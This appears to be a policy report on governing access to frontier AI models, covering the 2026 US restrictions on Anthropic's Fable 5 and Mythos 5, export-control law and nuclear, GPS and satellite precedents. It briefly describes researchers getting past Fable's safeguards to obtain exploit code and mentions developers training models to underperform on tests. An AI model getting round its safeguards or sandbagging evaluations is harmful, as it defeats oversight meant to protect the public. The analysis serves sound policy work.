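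That reviewer would also partly solve the problem of secret evidence. A customer cannot demand to see the logs that led to its suspension, because they may reveal how the provider catches attackers. An independent reviewer could read the logs in confidence and decide whether they support the provider's reason. The dispute process in existing contracts is too slow. Under OpenAI's agreement, a suspended start-up may spend 60 days in informal talks before arbitration begins, and could run out of money before then.

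A duty not to discriminate would go furthest. A provider that sells a model to some coding tools would have to sell it to all of them on similar terms, unless it could show a specific risk. This would have made Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf hard to defend, since Anthropic's main reason was who might buy Windsurf. Regulators would still have to decide which customers are similar, how to share out computing power when it is scarce, and whether the provider's own product counts as a customer. If it does not, OpenAI could give its own coding tool, Codex, each new model months before Codex's competitors without breaking the rule. If it does, OpenAI would have to offer those competitors the model at the same time, including any whose safeguards it had not yet checked.

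## Who should decide who gets access?

Under central access licensing, the provider makes the final decision about who may use a model, even if it has a duty to treat customers equally, unless the law gives that decision to someone else. Some participants in the 2018 workshop thought concentrated power was the biggest threat from AI, and hosted models give them two reasons to worry. First, the provider decides which hospitals, newspapers and governments may use a capability. Second, its own staff can use that capability without the limits they place on everyone else, and checking customers doesn't prevent this.

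### Does open release spread power?

Shevlane doubted that publishing a model would solve the problem. He used terms from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld to distinguish the freedom to act as one likes from the power to set rules for others. People who download a face-recognition model gain the freedom to run it, but the download gives them no power to stop a shop from using the same model to identify them. A provider that hosts the model could enforce a rule against such use, and the public could help write that rule.

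Open release gives nobody a say in common rules, but hosted access doesn't either unless someone builds the institutions for it. GPT-3's users had no vote on OpenAI's conditions. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld described immunities, which are protections against other people's power to change one's legal position. A downloaded model gives its owner something similar in practice. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, people who ran open-weight models on their own machines could keep working.

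Shevlane also argued that wide availability doesn't necessarily equalise power. Anyone can buy handcuffs, but they mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to arrest people. Similarly, employers can use AI to monitor their staff, and giving staff the same AI wouldn't let them monitor the boss. This argument is convincing for tools that work only for people with authority, money or data, but less so for a model that finds software flaws, because a volunteer needs no special authority to scan their own code. Central access can also create a new inequality between whoever controls the model and everyone else.

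Shevlane suggested that controlled access could even restrain the powerful, if a provider refused to serve a government that wanted AI for political repression. But the provider has to be able to withstand the consequences of refusing, and one that depends on a government for contracts and permits is a weak check on that government. In February 2026, the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which the Center for American Progress links to the company's attempt to negotiate the terms of a contract for classified systems.

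His last reply is that the law can take the decision away from the provider. Governments ban shops from selling alcohol to children, and they could set similar rules for access to AI or have an independent body set them. A shopkeeper knows the legal age, can ask for identification and can contest a fine. But when the US government took control of access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company had no published standard to meet and no reliable way to identify the people it had to exclude.

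### From company decisions to government decisions

Until mid-2026, developers decided who could use their models. They understood the models best and could act within hours, but they also profited from their own decisions. When Anthropic chose the partners for Project Glasswing, no outsider could overrule it. By July, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

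| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the models afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 | No change |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fable: the public; Mythos: selected defenders |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from both | No customers |
| 26 June | The department exempted listed partners from the Mythos 5 restriction | Mythos: certain US organisations |
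| 26 June | OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored Fable 5, a day after the controls ended | Fable: the public |
| 9 July | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 | The public |

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and design a voluntary scheme around it. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and defends secret government networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

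The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the order doesn't limit how long partners may have the model before the public does. Suppose a rival will publish a comparable model seven months after this one is finished. If the government keeps the model to itself for the first month, partners have six months to repair their software instead of seven, so the government's tests have to be useful enough to justify the delay.

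The order states that it creates no mandatory licence. It also creates no legally enforceable right, so a company that officials leave off the partner list can't sue under the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, warned that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, and that a federal store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

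### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a different, compulsory power. His letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone.

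Its customers would have had the same difficulty. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that such a restriction can also cover indirect use. If a hospital's scheduling software sent requests to Fable on behalf of a Canadian nurse, the hospital might have had to block the nurse or reroute the requests.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the cause as a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that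 every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

The company ran these tests itself and cited them in its own defence. But if the results are right, the bypass gave an attacker nothing new, so by the standard of marginal risk it was a poor reason to withdraw a product. Anthropic also objected that if a bypass like this were enough to block a product, nearly all new releases would stop, because no developer can rule out every bypass. Even a very small chance of success per attempt adds up over thousands of attempts.

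Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. It also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to help with testing, and faster warnings about serious bypasses. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Some of Anthropic's foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5, which at first returned only to a set of American organisations.

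### Is an answer an export?

Lutnick relied on export-control law, which covers technical knowledge as well as goods. A company that reveals controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States may have made a "deemed export" to that person's home country. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two grounds in the letter. The first is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the second covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm thought the models' reported hacking ability gave the second ground some factual basis, but found no precedent for applying that ground to every foreigner in the world.

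The larger problem is that Anthropic's customers never received the model. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer gets no technology or source code. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the department lacks it now.

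The government could reply that answers can give away a model's abilities, because rivals use them for distillation, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Deemed-export rules already exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same logic, a rival's ability to distil Fable from its answers does not make each answer a release of the model.

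The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that a single answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. An answer explaining how to build a restricted weapon component might qualify. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not name any controlled item.

The dispute over whether using a hosted model counts as an export affects every provider of hosted access. Central access licensing depends on the difference between using a model and receiving a copy. If the law treats both as exports, a provider that keeps its weights in its home country gains no legal advantage by doing so, and could need a licence for each foreign customer.

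On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the order. The controls ended a week later, and courts often dismiss a case once the order it challenges is no longer in force. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies. A challenger therefore has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, not just that the decision was unreasonable.

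### GPT-5.6 and a permission that nobody admits giving

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch. The company thought it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees this was "not our preferred long term model".

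In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including cyber defenders. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a wider release, but it also gave technical reasons. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

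CAISI, the government's testing centre, ran more tests while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly 13 days after the preview. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*), so outsiders can't tell whether the delay made the model safer.

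Public statements conflict on whether the government gave permission. OpenAI said it had received a green light, but a White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. A week earlier, according to GovCon Wire, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

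Both descriptions can be accurate in a narrow sense. No law required OpenAI to wait, but its main competitor had just lost two products to an order that came without warning. At a hearing in July, Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company can therefore legally decline to take part, but it risks a similar order if it does.

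### The case for government control

A government has better reasons than a company to worry about attacks on hospitals and power stations, and it may have secret intelligence about who is planning them. It also doesn't lose sales when it delays a model. Asked about a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler told Congress that the government assesses advanced models itself and did not base its June decision on a phone call.

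The other advantage is speed, since private letters to companies take effect at once, while public rules can take years to write. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. If Fable had given criminals a new way to attack banks, a department that had to consult the public first would have acted much too late. Even Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, though it wants a process set out in law.

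The June episode, however, is a poor argument for deciding quickly. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, and said such letters don't require a review. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the department withdrew a model whose safeguards the government's own testers rated highly.

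The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to a president controlling releases without a law or published rules. Officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's because the president's family had invested in it. The think tank has no evidence that either has happened, but under a secret process the public might never find out.

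*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of American politics, makes the more practical complaint that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get approval, and that even the administration did not seem to know which safeguards would satisfy it. Strict rules can be workable, but a developer can't design a model to meet a standard that doesn't exist yet, and without one it has to negotiate every release.

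Unexplained decisions also make people more likely to suspect a grudge. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic because of their dispute in February. The government also put pressure on OpenAI over GPT-5.6 two weeks later, which is some evidence against this. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order after its own, and without published reasons no one can say whether the difference was justified.

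### An unpublished framework

The August framework could have answered these complaints. In *The White House says its AI framework is done*, Constantin (2026) reported that the White House had finished it on time but would not disclose its contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent.

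The list of trusted partners is equally obscure. Outsiders have described only one formal document, Lutnick's letter of 26 June. Tech Policy Press reported that it removed the licence requirement for named organisations and their foreign employees. The letter specified who could use Mythos 5 but gave no criteria that others could try to meet. The Information found that companies wanting to join were confused about membership.

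The executive order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might get access to covered models. They are sensible choices, since they run essential services with small security teams. But they can't apply with confidence if they don't know the criteria.

The administration has since put more emphasis on companies' internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that six developers and chipmakers signed voluntary commitments in September to independent audits and stronger controls. On 3 December the White House gave them until the end of the month to hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Auditors may discover whether a company follows its own rules, but they do not decide who gets access. The Information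 reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework for deciding access.

### A shared host, a licence or a check at the data centre

Shevlane proposed a third option, in which an organisation would host models from many developers and decide who gets access. Its experts would set consistent rules about which users could have which capabilities, and monitor whether users followed them. A university laboratory that had trained a protein-design model could hand it to this organisation instead of keeping it secret or publishing it. Shevlane thought this would be most useful to developers without the money or staff to run a secure service.

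The shared host would have no product of its own to favour, which would remove the conflict of interest that troubled Windsurf and Cursor. But it would hold the weights of many models in one place, so a single theft could release all of them. A wrongly rejected researcher would also have nowhere else to apply. Leading developers would probably refuse to hand over weights worth billions of dollars.

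A more modest central body could check users without holding any models. It would vet a security engineer once, and OpenAI, Anthropic and others would accept the result. This would spare the engineer several applications and make it harder for a provider to reject a competitor's staff on a pretext. Each provider would still need to monitor use, because vetting is a weak guide to what someone will do next month. If the body wrongly approved or rejected someone, every provider that relied on it would also make that mistake.

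Under statutory licensing, a regulator with powers set by law would make the decision. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed safety standards for the most capable models, duties to register and report, and an authority to enforce compliance. The authority's strongest power would be to require developers to get a licence before deploying a model, or even before training one. They wanted developers to assess risks before release, let outsiders examine the models and keep monitoring for dangers afterwards.

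A government can license a model without choosing its users. The regulator could approve a provider's rules for vetting, appeals and monitoring, then check whether the provider follows them. Alcohol law works this way. The authorities license the shop and set the minimum age but do not approve each customer. In the GPT-5.6 preview, by contrast, officials approved individual companies, which gave those officials far more opportunity to reward friends.

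Licensing has drawbacks. Large companies can afford lawyers and withstand long delays, so a demanding process may protect them from smaller rivals. The regulator also needs people who understand the models, and the companies it oversees can pay those people much more. A licensing threshold based on today's best models would soon cover ordinary products unless the regulator kept revising it.

Congress could build on several proposals. The Center for American Progress describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems. The Congressional Research Service lists a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency and security testing, and another bill that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. Any of these would give the process a firmer legal basis than a power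 designed to control exports.

Cloud companies could also check customers who rent computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that they verify the identity of customers who rent very large amounts, much as banks verify account holders. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for reports on foreign customers who train large models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

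Unlike a provider's access rules, these checks can reach developers of open-weight models. They work much better for training than for use. Suppose cloud companies had to vet anyone renting 1,000 or more advanced processors. A developer training a leading model would need many more than that, but a criminal group could run a model the size of Kimi K3 on about 35. Lowering the threshold to 35 would catch the group if it rented the processors, but it would also catch a great many ordinary businesses and university departments.

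### What China and the United States count as crossing a border

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to offer access to it through a website, an app or an API. A company with customers in Singapore would therefore need a licence to install such a model in a data centre there, but not to keep the model in China and sell those customers its answers.

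Lutnick's June letter took the opposite position by restricting foreigners' use of models that never left Anthropic's control. The Chinese draft fits central access licensing better because it gives companies a reason to keep the weights in China. Another advantage is that the draft is public, so companies could read it before it took effect. It exempts technology already released as open source, so it does not require companies to recall models that anyone can download.

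The draft would not fully prevent misuse, which the Chinese commerce ministry gave as one of its concerns. A foreign criminal could still use a restricted model through its API, with only the company's own safeguards to stop them. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

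The United States has since adopted a rule about remote use of chips. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia processors in foreign data centres to get computing power without importing the hardware. Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips have needed a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Export law clearly covers physical products such as chips, so the rule seems less open than the June letter to the objection that remote access is not an export.

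A limit on computing power could also do more to preserve a head start. Unnamed sources quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) said that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to such computing power entirely. If that is right, a limit could delay the next open-weight model that matches a restricted American one by months. It would also hold back every harmless use of Moonshot's models, because a limit on chips applies to medical models as well as ones that hack.

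### What a fair procedure needs

Whoever decides should publish the criteria. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have begun drafting a scale for rating how serious a bypass is, and a government could adapt it. The scale rates how much new ability the bypass gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon report would have scored very low on new ability. An independent body should do the scoring, since a developer has an incentive to rate its own failures as minor.

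Some details, such as the questions in the government's hacking test, have to stay secret. If the government published them, developers could train their models to do badly on the test, and attackers might learn which skills officials feared most. But officials can still publish the kinds of ability they measure, the level that triggers a restriction and the safeguards required to lift it.

A company that loses access, or has to withdraw a model, also needs written reasons. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of the bypass and had to work out which report had prompted the order. It could have repaired the safeguard sooner if the letter had described the technique. The reasons given to customers can be shorter, because details might help an attacker, but a rejected applicant should at least learn whether the problem was their identity, purpose or past use.

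Deadlines keep a temporary restriction from becoming permanent because nobody gets around to lifting it. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. Suppose such a restriction expired after 14 days unless the government renewed it with written reasons. Lutnick could still have acted on the evening of 12 June, but by 26 June he would have had to justify in writing the last four days of keeping Fable 5 offline. The period in which only trusted partners have a model needs a similar limit.

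Appeals should go to someone who did not make the original decision. A rejected user could appeal to the independent reviewer who also handles suspensions by a provider. The reviewer should be able to order access, because only asking the provider to reconsider will not help a firm that competes with it. A developer facing a government order has to be able to appeal to a court, because an official reviewer would work for the same administration.

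Developers may be reluctant to use that right because they need the government's goodwill for their next release. In the summer of 2026, a customer brought the case against the Fable order. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, asked who outside the laboratories would have standing (a sufficient legal interest in the outcome) to bring such suits. A statute could settle this by giving affected customers and researchers a right to sue.

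American courts have experience with secret evidence in national security cases. In 2014 a federal appeals court held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that the president had ordered to sell its wind farms near a US Navy site, had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence before losing its property. The classified evidence could stay secret. Congress could give AI developers and their customers the same right before the government restricts access to a model, or soon afterward in an emergency.

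## What happened when nuclear, space and computing technologies were supplied under control?

Governments have placed conditions on the supply of risky technologies since the 1940s. They have proposed leasing nuclear fuel from an international owner, made a navigation signal less accurate for civilians, licensed photographs from space, required guards for exported computers and capped the strength of encryption. Some suppliers kept the technology and sold only what it produced, as a company hosting an AI model does, while others handed it over and had to rely on promises and inspections.

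### Leasing nuclear fuel

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need fuel with 3% to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. The same machines can produce both, so a country that enriches uranium for its own reactors could also enrich it for bombs. By the standard formula for enrichment work, reaching 4% for reactor fuel takes about three-quarters of the effort of reaching 90% for a bomb.

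*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which a group including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer prepared for the US State Department in 1946, proposed something close to central access licensing. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium, the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. It would also do all the research on nuclear explosives. Countries could build research reactors, and later power stations, under licence from the Authority, using fuel it leased to them. The fuel would be "denatured", or mixed with other varieties of the same element to make it hard to use in a bomb. A licensed power station would have no place to insert fresh uranium, because a reactor can turn uranium into plutonium.

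The drafters thought inspectors could not reliably tell whether a country was running a lawful plant for an unlawful purpose. Under their plan, any national uranium mine or enrichment plant would be illegal, whatever its purpose, so finding one would be enough to raise the alarm. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 similarly respond to the subject of a request without trying to infer the motive. The plan also gave much of the inspection work to the Authority's own researchers and engineers, because the drafters thought people who only inspected would fall behind the technology.

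No one ever tested the plan. Bernard Baruch presented a version of it to the United Nations in June 1946, adding the condition that no country could veto punishment for a violation. The UN's atomic energy commission approved it on 30 December by ten votes to none, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. The Department of Energy's history says it was a dead letter by early 1947. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that in August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly.

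Part of the technical basis was also weaker than the drafters hoped. In 1962 the United States exploded a bomb made with plutonium that it described as reactor-grade, which showed that the "wrong" mixture of plutonium could still work. AI providers also have difficulty making a safe product, because rivals can use a model's harmless answers to train their own model. AI also has no equivalent of uranium ore. An authority could try to control advanced chips, but they have many ordinary uses.

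### Centrifuges that their operators may not inspect

Urenco, which Britain, Germany and the Netherlands founded in 1971, put a more modest version of the idea into practice. It sells uranium enrichment to power companies, which receive the enriched uranium but not the gas centrifuges used to produce it. These are fast-spinning cylinders that separate heavier uranium atoms from lighter ones.

Urenco similarly has no access to the technology inside its own plants. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, explain that a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company, owns the secret designs and supplies the machines. Urenco and the French company Areva each owned half of that firm but ran their plants as "black boxes". A committee of the four governments oversees the secrets, and shareholders have no seat on it.

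Supplying centrifuges as black boxes still required sharing some classified details. Nuclear regulators needed them to check that the plants were safe, and workers needed them to assemble the centrifuges. Urenco's plant in New Mexico, which opened in 2010, required agreements between governments before any of this information could cross the Atlantic. UK Treaty Series' *Agreement regarding Protection of Information transferred into the United States of America* (1990) covered the early phase of an American project, and the Congressional Research Service (2014) describes a 1992 agreement that set the conditions for bringing in the centrifuge technology. AI developers could similarly limit which details each evaluator of a closed model sees, though an auditor needs to know much more about a model than a safety inspector needs to know about a centrifuge.

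Rules for customers do not necessarily bind the owners. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (July 2026) examined what would happen if Britain used Urenco's centrifuge technology to enrich uranium for its armed forces. The founding treaty forbids the three countries to exploit the centrifuge commercially outside Urenco, but it does not explicitly limit non-commercial use. Its ban on military use covers joint enterprises and countries without nuclear weapons, so it would not apply to a separate British facility. The people who worried in 2018 about concentrated power in AI had the same gap in mind, because a provider's terms of use restrict everyone except the provider.

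### A translator with access to the designs

Urenco's secrecy failed within a few years. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor in May 1972. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) records that Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week, with his employers' consent but without official clearance. In late 1974 the plant asked him to translate German documents on two advanced centrifuges, and he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. He left for Pakistan on 15 December 1975 with copied blueprints and the names of nearly 100 suppliers.

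Accounts differ on how early the Dutch could have caught Khan. Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence began monitoring him soon after he started work. *Part 1* (2021), an online collection of documents on the affair, finds no grounds for suspecting him before 1975. In both accounts, the contractor gave him the documents as part of his job, much as a contractor's employee reportedly helped outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview.

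Pakistan first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978, less than 28 months after Khan left, and had enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s. It had to buy special metals and electronics abroad, build a factory and learn to operate it, which gave other countries years of opportunities to intervene, but they used few of them. According to Laufer, American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that they could keep watching him, and Western intelligence apparently still missed his change from buyer to seller. His network later sold centrifuge parts to Iran and Libya, and probably to North Korea. Someone who stole a model's weights would need far less time, because the weights are already a working product and need only computers to run on.

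Countries could also build centrifuges without stolen designs. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, studied 21 centrifuge programmes and argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that the technical barrier had probably already fallen. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp dates its disappearance to the 1970s and 1980s and lists more than a dozen countries that developed centrifuges independently. Most of them never built a bomb, which Kemp attributes to their economic and political ties and a widely shared norm against nuclear weapons. Kemp recommends spending less effort on controlling technology and more on the reasons states want such weapons.

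Libya is the main exception to the falling barrier. It bought centrifuges, thousands of parts and weapon blueprints from Khan's network, reportedly for more than $100 million, but gave up its programme in December 2003 without a bomb. Kemp attributes such failures to institutions that could not manage a research programme. Someone who downloads an AI model needs much less organisation to use it, so AI developers cannot rely on poor organisation to prevent misuse. Norms are even less reliable, because the risk of losing trading partners may restrain a government but not an anonymous criminal.

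### A fuel reserve that nobody has needed

Countries that give up enrichment depend on a handful of suppliers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, therefore keeps a fuel bank, a reserve for members whose supply fails. Its board authorised the bank in December 2010, and the IAEA (2019) announced the final delivery nine years later. The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that fuel makers start from, at a plant in Kazakhstan. The IAEA describes it as a last resort for exceptional disruptions that neither the market nor any other arrangement can resolve. Russia, Britain and the United States offer their own supply guarantees.

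Nobody had requested uranium from the IAEA's fuel bank since it opened, according to the plant that stores it, as reported in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The lack of requests does not mean the bank failed, because it was meant to reassure countries that fuel would be available and so weaken their case for building their own enrichment plants. However, it is hard to name a country that gave up enrichment because of it. The bank is also small, with about enough uranium to fuel one large reactor.

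When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, hospitals and banks outside the United States had no equivalent of a uranium reserve to fall back on. An international body could keep a strong model on its own computers for customers who lose access through no fault of their own. Unlike uranium, which keeps for decades, a reserve model would be out of date within a year and would need expensive processors standing idle.

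### GPS and the error that receivers could subtract

The United States gave civilians a degraded service when it opened its satellite navigation system, GPS, to the world. A receiver works out its position from the time signals take to arrive from several satellites. From March 1990 the military deliberately made the satellites' clocks slightly wrong, under a policy called Selective Availability. The signals travel about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a clock error of 100 nanoseconds changes the measured distance to a satellite by about 30 metres. Civilian receivers were officially accurate to within 100 metres 95% of the time. Military receivers used secret keys to remove the error.

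The error that the US government added to the GPS signal could be corrected because everyone received the same error. Suppose a receiver stands on a spot whose position surveyors have measured exactly. A satellite is 20,200,000 metres away, but the signal implies 20,200,030. The receiver broadcasts a correction of minus 30 metres, and every boat in the area can apply it. Engineers call this differential GPS. During the 1990s, while another part of the government was paying to degrade the signal, the US Coast Guard built a network of these stations that gave ships an accuracy of better than 10 metres.

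The military had trouble with the policy too. It had too few military receivers for the Gulf War, so it issued thousands of civilian ones and switched off the degradation while its troops depended on them. In 1995 a committee of the National Research Council recommended ending the policy, partly because an enemy could use corrections as easily as civilians could. On 1 May 2000 President Clinton announced that the degradation would stop at midnight. At one government measuring station, the radius containing 95% of positions shrank from 45 metres to 6.3 metres.

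By then GPS had more than 4 million users, and the government had found a way to protect itself by denying the signal only in a particular region during a conflict. In 2007 it decided that its next generation of satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal.

Fable's rerouting of hacking requests to a weaker model resembles Selective Availability, since the public gets a worse service than vetted users in one respect. A model's bad answer contains no fixed error that a user can subtract, but some users can easily check answers, which has a similar effect. An attacker can test each exploit the weaker model writes and ask again until one works. The provider would have the advantage of seeing these repeated requests, whereas the GPS operators had no record of who received the signal because the satellites only broadcast.

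### Satellite images and the rule of "already available"

American companies that sell satellite images operate under government licences. A 1992 law created the system, and in 1994 President Clinton's administration allowed the sale of much sharper images. The government still limited how much detail companies could sell. It also reserved the power, known as shutter control, to stop them from photographing certain places or selling images of them in a crisis. Of the space and computing cases, this is the closest to a hosted model, because the company supplies images but keeps the satellite.

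The US government found it easier to restrict satellite images by buying them than by ordering companies not to sell them. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, it paid about $1.9 million a month for exclusive rights to images of the area from Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite. This kept newspapers and aid agencies from buying the images, without a ban that companies could challenge in court. Officials can also cut off a particular customer. In March 2025 the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images supplied through a US government programme.

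Foreign competition gradually undermined American limits on the detail of commercial satellite images. One-metre images from the American satellite Ikonos went on sale around the start of 2000, and an Israeli company launched a satellite with comparably sharp images in 2006. Once buyers could get the same images elsewhere, American limits only moved sales abroad.

The Commerce Department built this into a rule that took effect in July 2020. The rule sorts satellite systems by what else is on the market. If foreign companies offer substantially the same images, the American company faces only minimal conditions and is exempt from shutter control. If only other American companies offer them, shutter control applies. If nobody else offers them, the government can add temporary conditions, which normally last one year and cannot exceed three. In August 2023 the department removed 39 such conditions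 from existing licences.

A restriction tied to what competitors sell works only if someone keeps checking the market. A 1996 US law tied the permitted detail of satellite images of Israel to what other commercial sources sold. The government kept the limit at two metres until July 2020, although the archaeologists Andrea Zerbini and Michael Fradley had shown in 2018 that half-metre images from French satellites were on sale. An expiry date avoids this problem because the restriction lapses unless an official renews it.

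Applied to AI, the 2020 rule would have treated Mythos Preview as a novel system in April 2026 and allowed temporary limits on it. After the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the rule would no longer have justified limiting Mythos 5's skill at attacking simulated networks, though limits on writing exploits might have stayed. Equivalence is harder to measure for AI models than for satellites. Engineers can verify a satellite's sharpness as a number, though officials also consider how often it passes overhead and which wavelengths it records. Two AI models can have the same average score and differ greatly in the one skill that matters. A wrong judgement about a picture of an airfield is also rarely as serious as one about help with a biological weapon.

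### Supercomputers with guards

A supercomputer has to be installed in the customer's building. During the Cold War and for some years after it, the United States required a security plan for many supercomputer sales. The buyer promised to use the machine only for approved work, kept logs of what ran on it, controlled who could log in and posted security staff. The manufacturer often had its own people on site to advise the security staff. Citizens of certain countries could not use the machine without permission. American officials worried mainly that buyers would use the computers to design nuclear weapons and missiles or to break codes.

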